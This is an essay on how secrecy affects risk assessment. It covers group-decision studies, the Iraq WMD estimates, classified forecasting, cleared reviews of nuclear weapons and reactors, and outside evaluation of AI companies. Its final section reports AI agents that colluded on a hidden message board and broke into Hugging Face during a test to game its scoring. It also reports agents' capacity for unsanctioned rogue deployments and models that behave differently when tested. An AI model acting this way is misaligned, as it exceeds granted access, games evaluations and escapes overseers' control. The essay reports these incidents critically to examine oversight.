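Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in this analysis, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This effect is large and has far more data behind it than anything in the groupthink literature. Larger groups spent a greater share of their time on what everybody already knew. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of AI language models make many of the same mistakes, citing a test of 65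 hidden-profile problems.

Compartmentalization creates hidden profiles by design. Suppose a project's general briefing gives all six of its teams the same four reasons to think a plant is safe. There are also six warning signs, and each team knows about a different one. Every team has four reasons for confidence and one for concern, so all six team leaders honestly recommend going ahead. The director sees six apparently independent opinions in favor, although the teams together know of six warning signs and only four reasons for confidence. Knowledge about Oak Ridge was divided in much the same way, with people at one site knowing the physics and people at another knowing the floor plan.

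A compartmented project is worse off than the students in two ways. The students could share everything they knew, but a need-to-know rule can forbid an engineer from mentioning the one fact that would change the decision. They also knew that others might have different facts, which a person in a compartment may have no reason to suspect.

In other respects the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that the ones everyone shared would mislead, and nobody knows how often that happens in real projects. Professionals also have weeks to talk, can write things down, and usually know which colleague is the expert on what. Open science also divides facts among many people, but anyone who suspects a connection can look up the facts they're missing, while someone in a compartmented project first has to get permission.

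Lifting the restrictions late may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people working alone some of the facts, then the record of a discussion that contained all of them. Hardly anyone found the best answer, because people judged the new facts by whether they fitted their first preference. A reviewer who sees all the evidence before forming an opinion therefore has an advantage over a team that receives the missing half of the evidence only a week before the test.

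### The assessments of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a classified joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear program. Two official inquiries with access to the secret files then examined why the estimate had been wrong.

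The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. Analysts treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite case, but did not use them.

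That diagnosis has the same weakness as Janis's cases, because the committee already knew the outcome when it looked for symptoms. Its findings about withheld information are more concrete. The committee complained that the CIA restricted reports from human sources so tightly that analysts who needed them could not get them. It also described a dispute about aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department, which employed the government's leading specialists on the subject, thought they probably were not. The CIA left the Energy Department out when it had the tubes tested. A CIA analyst explained that they had been trying to "prove some things that we wanted to prove".

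In March 2005, a presidential commission led by federal judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. It said that analysts had been too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Much of the report concerned an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He had made up the story, but the agencies relied on him for virtually everything they believed about these laboratories.

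German intelligence controlled access to Curveball and passed summaries of his statements to the American military, which circulated about a hundred reports. The analysts who relied on them had never met him. The only American official who met him before the war came away with doubts. In the autumn of 2002 a German officer warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. CIA officers argued about this for months, but Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of the warning before he described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. When the official who had met Curveball raised his concerns just before the speech, a CIA manager answered that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said.

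The commission found a similar failure with another source, whom military intelligence had labeled a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody withdrew his earlier report, and it still appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. The president's daily intelligence briefings made matters worse, because their repetition made a few sources seem like many, and readers who could not see who the sources were had no way to count them.

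Outsiders quickly exposed one piece of false evidence against Iraq. In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA copies of documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within about a month, the agency told the Security Council that they were forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had been out of office for more than ten years. A State Department analyst had also suspected a forgery months earlier, but his doubts had not stopped the claim.

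Secrecy explains only part of the error. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and several foreign governments and many independent experts also expected to find weapons in 2003. An open assessment would probably have led to the same general suspicion, but with less confidence in the claims about mobile laboratories and uranium. Secrecy also made the threat look more certain to the public. The Senate committee pointed out that the agencies removed many of the classified estimate's dissents and expressions of doubt from the unclassified version.

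### Does a "secret" stamp make information seem better?

People may also trust information more because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. They took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. The experimenters told some readers that one paper had been secret and the other public, and told the rest the reverse. People tended to think that whichever paper carried the "secret" label was more accurate and better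 reasoned. In the third experiment, people rated a single council document more highly when they believed it had been secret. People also tend to think that decisions based on secret information are wiser, as two of the researchers wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

Only the label changed, so it must have caused the difference in ratings. But someone who knows nothing else about a document might reasonably take secrecy as a weak sign of quality, because governments do classify some of their best information. The participants were members of the public, and intelligence officers who see secret reports every day may be less impressed by a secret label, or they may have come to distrust anything unclassified.

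No one seems to have directly replicated the three experiments. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes the nearest later work, in which Victoria Parker and colleagues studied claims that someone had censored information, for example about vaccine risks. Their results suggest a more complicated pattern, since people's reactions depended on their politics. But censored information differs from classified information, because the public may suspect the censor of hiding the truth while trusting the government agency that wrote a secret memo.

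If the effect holds for officials, it would make a closed program's errors harder to correct. A minister given a secret risk estimate and a published criticism of it would lean toward the secret estimate before reading either.

### Forecasters with and without secret information

A more direct test is to ask people with and without access to secrets the same questions and see who is right. American intelligence agencies came close to doing this. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff used points to buy and sell shares in future events. If a share pays one point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon, a price of 0.6 points implies about a 60% chance of a test. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

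The agencies also paid for a public forecasting tournament. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their forecasts. In 2013 a *Washington Post* column reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted messages. Many people have repeated that figure as proof that secret information is worth little.

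Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at the company that grew out of the project, reported that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. This method used both ordinary volunteers and the project's elite "superforecasters", and nobody compared the superforecasters alone with intelligence analysts.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argued that much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. Its formula gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The classified market did neither. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, but a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

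Once both groups used the same method, access to secrets made little visible difference in either direction. Secret information didn't give the analysts a large advantage, but there was also no sign that working in secret had damaged their judgment. The comparison is rough because some analysts may have been guessing casually about subjects outside their specialty, such as an East Africa specialist forecasting the price of the ruble.

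Secrecy may have hurt the market itself, though, by limiting who could trade. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's article, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting, pointed out that prediction markets need many active traders, which a classified market cannot easily get. This disadvantage would exist even if each analyst judged perfectly well.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives the best evidence that people can judge well inside a closed organization. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of intelligence reports. The forecasts came from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and concerned the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014). In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50%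 to one that didn't.

Their probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that events to which they gave a certain chance happened about that often. The errors mostly came from too little confidence, especially on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes could correct most of this with a formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

In this formula, f is the analyst's forecast, t is the corrected forecast, and a sets the strength of the correction. The best value of a for this unit was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92% and leaves 50% unchanged. The correction reduced the average gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The same kind of adjustment helped the Good Judgment Project, which supports Leech and Yagudin's point that part of the project's lead comes from arithmetic.

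These results call for some caution because Barnes had worked in the unit he was scoring. About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, and roughly 16% of all the forecasts had no number attached. The results were still good when Mandel and Barnes counted both groups under pessimistic assumptions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) reports a similar result for 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The Canadian record shows that closed forecasting can be good, but not whether open forecasting would have been better, because no outside group answered the same questions.

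The questions were also very different from a catastrophic-risk estimate, because most were resolved within a year and analysts could learn from their mistakes. An engineer who puts the chance of a reactor explosion at one in a million per year gets no such feedback.

Most intelligence organizations do not score their forecasts this way, and those that have a useful check can still ignore it. By one official's estimate, analysts cited the American prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics, and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities.

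Researchers disagree about whether the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that it was. But the reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts had to read them and estimate what probabilities the writers had meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) objected to that step. Analysts who were better forecasters themselves also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, which suggests that the study partly measured the analysts' own forecasting skill.

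### When the public can read the transcript

Openness could improve judgment by making people answer for it. In experiments that Esser reviewed, groups whose members expected to account for their decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects only in groups of men. But people who expect an audience may be afraid to say anything awkward, and the US central bank provides unusually good evidence of this.

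The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, meets in private. Its staff had recorded the meetings for years to help write the minutes, but most members did not know anyone kept the transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them five years after each meeting. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought nobody would ever read it with what they said once they knew the public would.

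Ellen Meade, an economist, found in 2005 that about 30% of members' statements on interest rates in discussion differed from Greenspan's proposal, but only about 7.5% of their public votes were formal dissents. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, then compared the meetings before and after the disclosure and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew the transcripts would be published.

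Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyze what members talked about. They concentrated on new members, who had the most to gain or lose from their reputations. After the change, new members came better prepared, and their remarks on the economy included more figures and covered a wider range of topics. But when the committee discussed what to do, new members took less part in the back-and-forth and sounded more like Greenspan. They also became more influential in later discussion, so Hansen and colleagues thought the better preparation probably did more good than the greater conformity did harm.

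This evidence comes from a single change in one committee, so other explanations are possible. Early in 1994 the committee also began announcing its interest-rate decisions immediately, and Greenspan's growing reputation through the decade would have made him harder to contradict anyway. The evidence is still better than most in this field because the same people did the same job before and after the change.

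The committee published a record of who said what, but a risk estimate can be openly reviewed without one. A closed program could let its staff argue in private and then publish, without names, their final argument, the data behind it and any remaining objections.

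## Can reviewers with security clearances do the work of open review?

A closed program that wants to publish its final argument and data may have to keep some of the data secret. The usual substitute for open criticism is review by people with security clearances, which Congress and the weapons agencies have used on American nuclear weapons for decades. Two studies of reactor accidents, one withheld and one published, suggest what such review may miss.

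### What secrecy protects

Publishing some technical details would help others build weapons. The Soviet scientist Emanuel learned something about the Bravo device from fallout doses that the Americans had published for the public's safety, and nobody can make published data secret again. An explanation of how a warhead might go off by accident could also help someone who wants to set it off.

Some debates are also franker in private. Members of the US central bank's interest-rate committee disagreed with their chairman less once they knew the public would read the transcripts. For this reason, American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold internal advice even when it isn't classified.

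Secrecy can also make a review deeper. Cleared reviewers have closely studied records of nuclear tests that no government would give to strangers. Opening such a review to many critics may realistically mean showing them very little of the evidence, when a few cleared reviewers could see nearly all of it.

Agencies tend to withhold more than these arguments justify. They can avoid helping a bomb-maker by withholding particular details, and can protect candor mainly by withholding who said what in a meeting. Neither aim is usually a good reason to hide a conclusion, such as a finding that a weapon is less safe than its designers had thought.

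### The Drell panel

The long dispute over the SRAM-A, the bomber-carried missile that Sandia had warned about, became public in the spring of 1990. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, then asked three physicists for an independent review of nuclear weapon safety. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, and the other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of Livermore.

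They asked how to strengthen the government's safety process, whether its criteria were appropriate, and whether existing and planned weapons met them. The energy secretary promised his department's full cooperation. The panel received formal briefings, visited a submarine base and a bomber base, and reported in December 1990.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the public part of a panel's report, contained one alarming technical finding: the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. Faster computers had recently allowed scientists to simulate a warhead accident in three dimensions instead of two, which showed that the older simulations were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Limited computing power explains this model failure better than secrecy does. The panel seems to have passed the discovery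 on to Congress rather than made it.

The panel also found that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, which had been available since the 1970s. For some weapons, nobody had the data for a credible safety analysis. Drell and his colleagues thought it physically impossible to confirm the official one-in-a-million standard for every contingency. They wanted to require designers to show that a weapon was safe, not rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

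The panel criticized the people in charge most sharply. Government review groups had raised long-standing safety concerns in 1985 and 1988, yet the panel found that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade. The committee responsible for bringing safety problems to top officials was chaired by a one-star admiral, although some of its members had two stars. The panel called this a career-threatening conflict of interest. It proposed a "red team" for each weapon that would include no one from the weapon's development team and could take a dispute directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if lower-level officials could not settle it.

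It is hard to tell how much difference the panel made. The defense secretary took the SRAM-A off alert in June 1990, after the public disclosure but six months before the panel reported. Later in the decade, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, which advocates disarmament, concluded that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, partly by retiring older weapons. The government would have retired many of those weapons anyway because the Cold War had ended.

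### JASON and the aging of plutonium

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who advise the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. One of its best-known reviews examined how long pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, last. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so a pit may eventually stop working properly. The answer affected whether the country needed an expensive new pit factory.

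The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, previously accepted a lifetime of 45 years for plutonium pits, according to *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006) by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. In 2004, the group had asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review and an unclassified report. Congress required both, as the NNSA acknowledged when it submitted the result.

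JASON had to judge whether the laboratories' estimates were scientifically valid. Its members received briefings from July 2004 onward and spent separate sessions on the records of past underground tests and on the statistics. They saw most of the lifetime estimates in June 2006, while the laboratories still had time to revise them.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) reported that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had remedies planned or under way for the rest. The laboratories' own minimum for most pits was 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). The reviewers were slightly more optimistic than the laboratories, and both groups' figures were well above the earlier estimate of 45 years.

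The method behind the estimates compares a margin with an uncertainty. The margin, M, is the amount by which a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far the calculation might be off. A pit's lifetime, T, ends when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty:

M(T) = U(T)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin starts at 10 and shrinks by 0.05 a year, while the uncertainty stays at 4. The lifetime is then 120 years. If a reviewer shows that the uncertainty is really 7, the lifetime drops to 60 years, even though the plutonium is aging at the same rate. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with small margins, different ways of handling the errors would give different lifetimes. A good statistician who has never designed a weapon could help with that problem.

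JASON also pointed to gaps in the evidence. The laboratories had measured the strength of aged plutonium in slow tests at ordinary temperatures, and it was unclear how well the results applied to an explosion. JASON's most urgent recommendation was further peer review of the estimates for several weapons. The laboratories had largely completed that review by the time the public version appeared.

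The NNSA wanted to build a new generation of warheads, and according to the American Physical Society, the result put the need for them in doubt. JASON reached a similar conclusion in 2009, when a House subcommittee asked it to review the program for extending the lives of existing warheads. Kristensen and Oelrich (2009), in *JASON and Replacement Warheads*, called that study an unambiguous rejection of official claims that the country had to replace some or all of its weapons to keep the arsenal reliable.

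Representative Michael Turner read the same study differently. According to Arms Control Today's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, he thought it gave little confidence that the weapons complex could sustain the stockpile over the long term without testing. The subcommittee had published the summary, so people outside the government could at least argue about what it meant.

### Two laboratories that check each other

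Los Alamos and Livermore have the skills and computer codes to redo each other's work, and few other reviewers do. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how the government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to provide competition and reduce the risk of groupthink. Livermore scientists later developed a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that it would not work.

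The laboratories came to depend more on each other after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. Since 2003 the law has required red teams from all three weapons laboratories (Sandia is the third) to challenge the annual assessment of each weapon. In another program, which began in 2008, a team at one laboratory assesses the other's weapons with its own models and reports to the other's director. Livermore assessed four types of weapon under this program in 2020, according to a government evaluation, the *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020).

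Congress asked for an outside judgment of the whole system, and the NNSA paid for it. The National Academies appointed a committee whose members all had security clearances and a direct or indirect connection with the laboratories. The members visited all three and sent questions in advance, but they relied on each laboratory to choose suitable speakers.

The committee concluded that peer review was "healthy and robust". It knew of few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. The National Academies reported that the committee looked for problems reviewers had missed and found no clear example.

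That last result is weaker than it sounds, since a committee could also find no failures if nothing had happened to reveal them. Before 1992 the United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and the results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. Since then, no test has been able to expose an error that both laboratories missed.

The committee thought that much of the benefit of review comes before the reviewers arrive. People who have to explain their work to a competent rival recheck it first, and they are more likely than the reviewers to spot a subtle mistake. A secret program can get this benefit without admitting the public, provided the reviewers know enough that the staff expect them to expose mistakes.

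The committee's criticisms were mostly about independence. It warned that a panel of only insiders could be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses, and found that Sandia used outside experts too little. The National Academies also reported concerns that Los Alamos and Livermore were becoming more alike, because staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share codes. In a multiyear effort in 1996 and 1997, separate teams had checked one warhead from the beginning. Officials later replaced that procedure with smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

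The National Academies recommended written rules for reviews at the two design laboratories, more outsiders at Sandia, and separate design teams that keep using different methods. They also wanted rival designers to criticize each other's proposals before officials saw them. A recent competition for a new warhead had skipped this step and left deep resentment.

### The reactor study that stayed in the drawer

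The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study of a severe reactor accident. A congressman's question led the AEC to start revising the study in the summer of 1964. Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that provided government insurance for reactor accidents because private insurers would not cover the worst ones.

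Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a large reactor in which every safety system failed. They found that the consequences were 40 to 100 times worse than in the 1957 study, and that the accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and do $17 billion in damage (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992).

The AEC hired a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, hoping that a low number would make these figures less frightening. American reactors had run for a total of about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. From that record the company could be 95% sure only that the risk was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor per year. If the risk were exactly 1 in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%.

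The company's experts believed the true risk was much lower. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the revision, drafted a section citing their judgment that it might be as low as one in a billion. The estimates from the operating record and from the experts differed by a factor of two million, and the AEC had little evidence for choosing between them.

Officials discussed all this bluntly among themselves. They then showed the drafts to a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, which urged them to say as little as possible. One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors near cities on the grounds that the risk was small, while telling Congress that manufacturers could not be expected to bear that risk.

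He lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the earlier study, but did not say how much more. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a proposed reactor in California, asked for the new study, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC did not release the working papers until 1973.

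Walker worked as a historian for the AEC's successor agency, which gave him full access to its files. He calls the decision ill-advised and inept, but thinks scientists lost little, because the revision contained no major new insight into reactor safety. Ford is much harsher in *The cult of the atom*, accusing senior officials of suppressing alarming reports and pressing their authors to keep quiet.

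Walker is probably right about the contents, but critics might still have made good use of them. The gap between 1 in 500 and one in a billion was an obvious thing to question, and publication might have pushed the AEC to begin studying accident probabilities systematically sooner than it did, in 1972. The secrecy also did nothing to protect weapons. It kept an awkward number from opponents of reactors, while reactor vendors could read the drafts and object.

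### The reactor study that came out

The new work became the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team traced the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a meltdown, estimated the probability of each step, and combined the estimates. The AEC published a draft in August 1974, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final version in October 1975. The team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

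Dozens of specialists had worked on the draft of the Reactor Safety Study, and the Atomic Energy Commission had reviewed it internally. In 1975, a study group of the American Physical Society, made up of physicists outside the project, reported that the draft had left out most of the radiation people would receive from contaminated ground in the years after an accident, and so had greatly underestimated later deaths from cancer. Rasmussen's team raised the estimate in the final version.

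Critics were not satisfied, and Congressman Morris Udall pressed the commission for another review. In 1977 the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, who had also led the Physical Society's study. The group included Frank von Hippel, a well-known critic of nuclear safety policy, and a member from the electricity industry's research institute.

In its September 1978 report, the Lewis group praised Rasmussen's method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were poor, and the calculations were so hard to follow that proper peer review was difficult. The group also thought that the summary described the study badly and made reactors look safer than the analysis could support. It thought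 Rasmussen's team had not adequately answered some of its critics.

Publication had revealed that the study omitted a source of radiation, overstated its precision and included a misleading summary. Finding these flaws required no secret information. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

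Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that regulators gave these risks too little attention. Publishing the warning was not enough to make regulators act on it in time.

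The two studies are not a controlled comparison. The later one was much larger and used better methods, so there was more in it to correct. The Lewis group was also an appointed panel, and its corrections came four years after the draft. But it could build on criticism from people the AEC had never consulted, and the Brookhaven scientists' work never received such criticism.

### What cleared review depends on

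Five conditions seem to matter for cleared review: who picks the reviewers, whether they see the raw data, whether any come from another field, whether they can publish, and whether the project has to reply. The three weapons reviews met these conditions to different degrees.

| | Drell panel | JASON, 2007 | Los Alamos and Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the reviewers | Congress | JASON | The other laboratory |
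| What they saw | Classified briefings and two bases | Test records, experiments and estimates | Nearly everything, plus their own calculations |
| Members from other fields | Two of three | Most | Few |
| What the public saw | All but the sections on particular weapons and earlier reviews | A shortened report | Very little |
| Who had to reply | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The design team, through its director |

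Choosing reviewers independently of the project helps most when the project has a stake in the answer. The trade association's committee had relevant expertise, but it also had an obvious reason to want the Brookhaven results withheld. Even independently chosen reviewers are limited if the project sets their questions. In the program begun in 2008, each laboratory director chooses which issues the other laboratory will assess, so the reviewers may never consider a danger that the director has not thought of. This is also a concern for the outside evaluators whom AI companies admit.

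The clearest evidence for giving reviewers access to raw data comes from French Polynesia, where the IAEA's reviewers accepted the numbers without checking them and so could not catch the errors. JASON did better because it examined the test records themselves and asked how accurate the old measurements were.

The case for outside expertise is less settled. The National Academies distinguish JASON from true peers because its members could not do the laboratories' work themselves. Only a true peer can rerun a warhead calculation, as Livermore did with Bravo's. In the weapons reviews, no outsider is known to have found a serious flaw that the specialists missed. Better examples of outsiders finding flaws come from published work, such as the missing radiation in the reactor study and the philosopher's objection to the collider's safety case. Nobody had chosen those critics in advance for their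 expertise.

Publicity got officials to act on the SRAM-A within weeks, after they had put off the problem for years. When reviewers hold clearances, the agency under review usually still decides what is published. In July 2026 the government supplied JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a two-page summary marked unclassified, with all the findings blacked out under the exemption for internal advice. It released the same pages in full on 7 August.

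JASON's findings contained no obvious secrets. Plutonium in the stockpile was aging slowly, and the changes did not cast doubt on present weapons. JASON also wanted rigorous outside review of some difficult statistical work before anyone used it for important decisions. Liang (2026) points out in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the findings may complicate the NNSA's case for large-scale production of new pits at a plant for which it has tentatively budgeted $25 billion. The agency may have had other reasons for delaying the findings' release, but it still withholds the full report, which Congress had commissioned.

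Even a published finding can go unanswered. In 2007 JASON recommended more research on how plutonium ages. Twelve years later it told the NNSA that the work had not been "sufficiently prioritized over the past decade". The NNSA agreed in a letter to a Senate subcommittee that accompanies *Pit Aging* (2020), and it began a ten-year research plan in 2021. The agency answered because the Senate had asked for the new assessment. The laboratories handle their annual reviews better, since the director has to consider both the rival team's assessment and his own designers' response to it.

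A skeptic could accept all five conditions and still doubt that cleared reviewers are independent. There are few of them, and they tend to know each other. Foster had run one of the laboratories whose weapons he was reviewing. Drell led the 1990 panel and also co-wrote the 2007 JASON report. The government pays for most of this work, and reviewers who want to be asked back have a reason to soften their criticism.

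The record does not support the strongest version of this objection, because people inside a small community can evidently disagree in public, even against their sponsors' interests. Drell's panel told Congress that some warheads were more dangerous than experts had believed, and JASON twice undercut the NNSA's case for new warheads. Los Alamos discredited Livermore's laser even though the two laboratories had the same employer.

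Shared assumptions are harder to rule out. Both laboratories learned much of what they know from the same old tests, and JASON learned most of what it knew about pits from the laboratories. An agency could measure the problem by planting errors in a technical report, as the *BMJ* did to test its reviewers, then counting how many its own staff, a rival laboratory and newly cleared outsiders each find.

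## How much of AI developers' risk assessment can outsiders check?

By late 2026, the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine models and records that the public cannot see. This is cleared review under a contract instead of a security clearance. The evaluators can check a good deal of what the companies say about their own risks, but everyone else can check much less because the companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports before publication.

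### What the companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish a *system card* with each major model, describing the model's results in safety tests. Each company also has a safety framework, which sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic also publishes *risk reports*, in which it argues that its models pose a stated level of danger at a given date. These reports are the closest thing in AI to a collider's safety case, because a critic can attack the argument step by step.

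Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its risk estimates for two of the four threats it considers, though neither went above "low". It also admitted that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Outsiders would probably not have learned of either problem if the companies had not disclosed them.

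Both companies also withhold a lot of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons. Some information could help people misuse the models, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. The first reason resembles the case for keeping warhead details secret, but withholding commercially sensitive information protects a company from its competitors.

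OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it has had some control over what readers learn about the results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

### Models that only staff use

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. During that time the model may write the company's code, run experiments and help build its successor. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could automate its own research and speed up sharply without anyone outside noticing. It also warned that a model nobody fully controlled could do harm before the public knew it existed. The report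 recommended that companies' safety frameworks cover internal use as well as release.

Outside evaluators usually got the finished model shortly before it went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because the worst failures may come during internal deployment. Many of these failures depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it.

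Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI was running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The problem began well before any model was ready for release, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published a short independent investigation of the break-in that August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Someone with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have found this out.

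METR had already tried to assess internal agents more broadly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

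That is a more worrying conclusion than a reader could have drawn from most product announcements. But the terms of the exercise limit what readers can conclude from it. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left. The four that stayed could redact or anonymize anything non-public, and METR disclosed this only where it thought the omission mattered a great deal. The companies could not block the report, though, which METR considered an improvement on its earlier agreements.

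### Who can redact, delay or veto

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. The agreements that followed differ a lot.

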